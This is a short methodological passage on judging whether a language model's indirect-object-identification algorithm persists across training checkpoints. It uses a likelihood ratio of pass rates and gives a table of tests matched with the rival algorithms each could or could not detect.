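One way to judge a test of persistence is to ask how much more likely a pass is if the algorithm stayed the same than if a particular rival replaced it:

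$$\text{strength of evidence} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{same algorithm})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{rival algorithm})}$$

Suppose a model that kept its algorithm would pass the test 95% of the time. If a model that had switched to a rival algorithm would pass 90% of the time, the ratio of the two pass rates is about 1.06, and a pass is almost no evidence that the algorithm persisted. If the switched model would pass only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.5, and a pass is much stronger evidence. The ratio can be high for one rival and close to 1 for another, so researchers who claim that the algorithm persisted need to state which rivals their test could have detected.

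| Test repeated at each checkpoint | A rival it could detect | A rival it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary IOI prompts | Choosing either name at random | Never giving the name mentioned last |
| Accuracy on TripleIO prompts | Discarding the name that occurs most often | Never giving the name mentioned last |
| The three ratios from Tigges and colleagues | A method that relies mainly on heads with unfamiliar roles | Suppressing "John" more and copying "Mary" less |
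| Exchanging the position signal, using a linear conversion and new names | A method that ignores where the repeated name first appeared | Another way of finding that position |
| The same exchange with a highly flexible conversion and familiar names | Possibly none | Almost any method |
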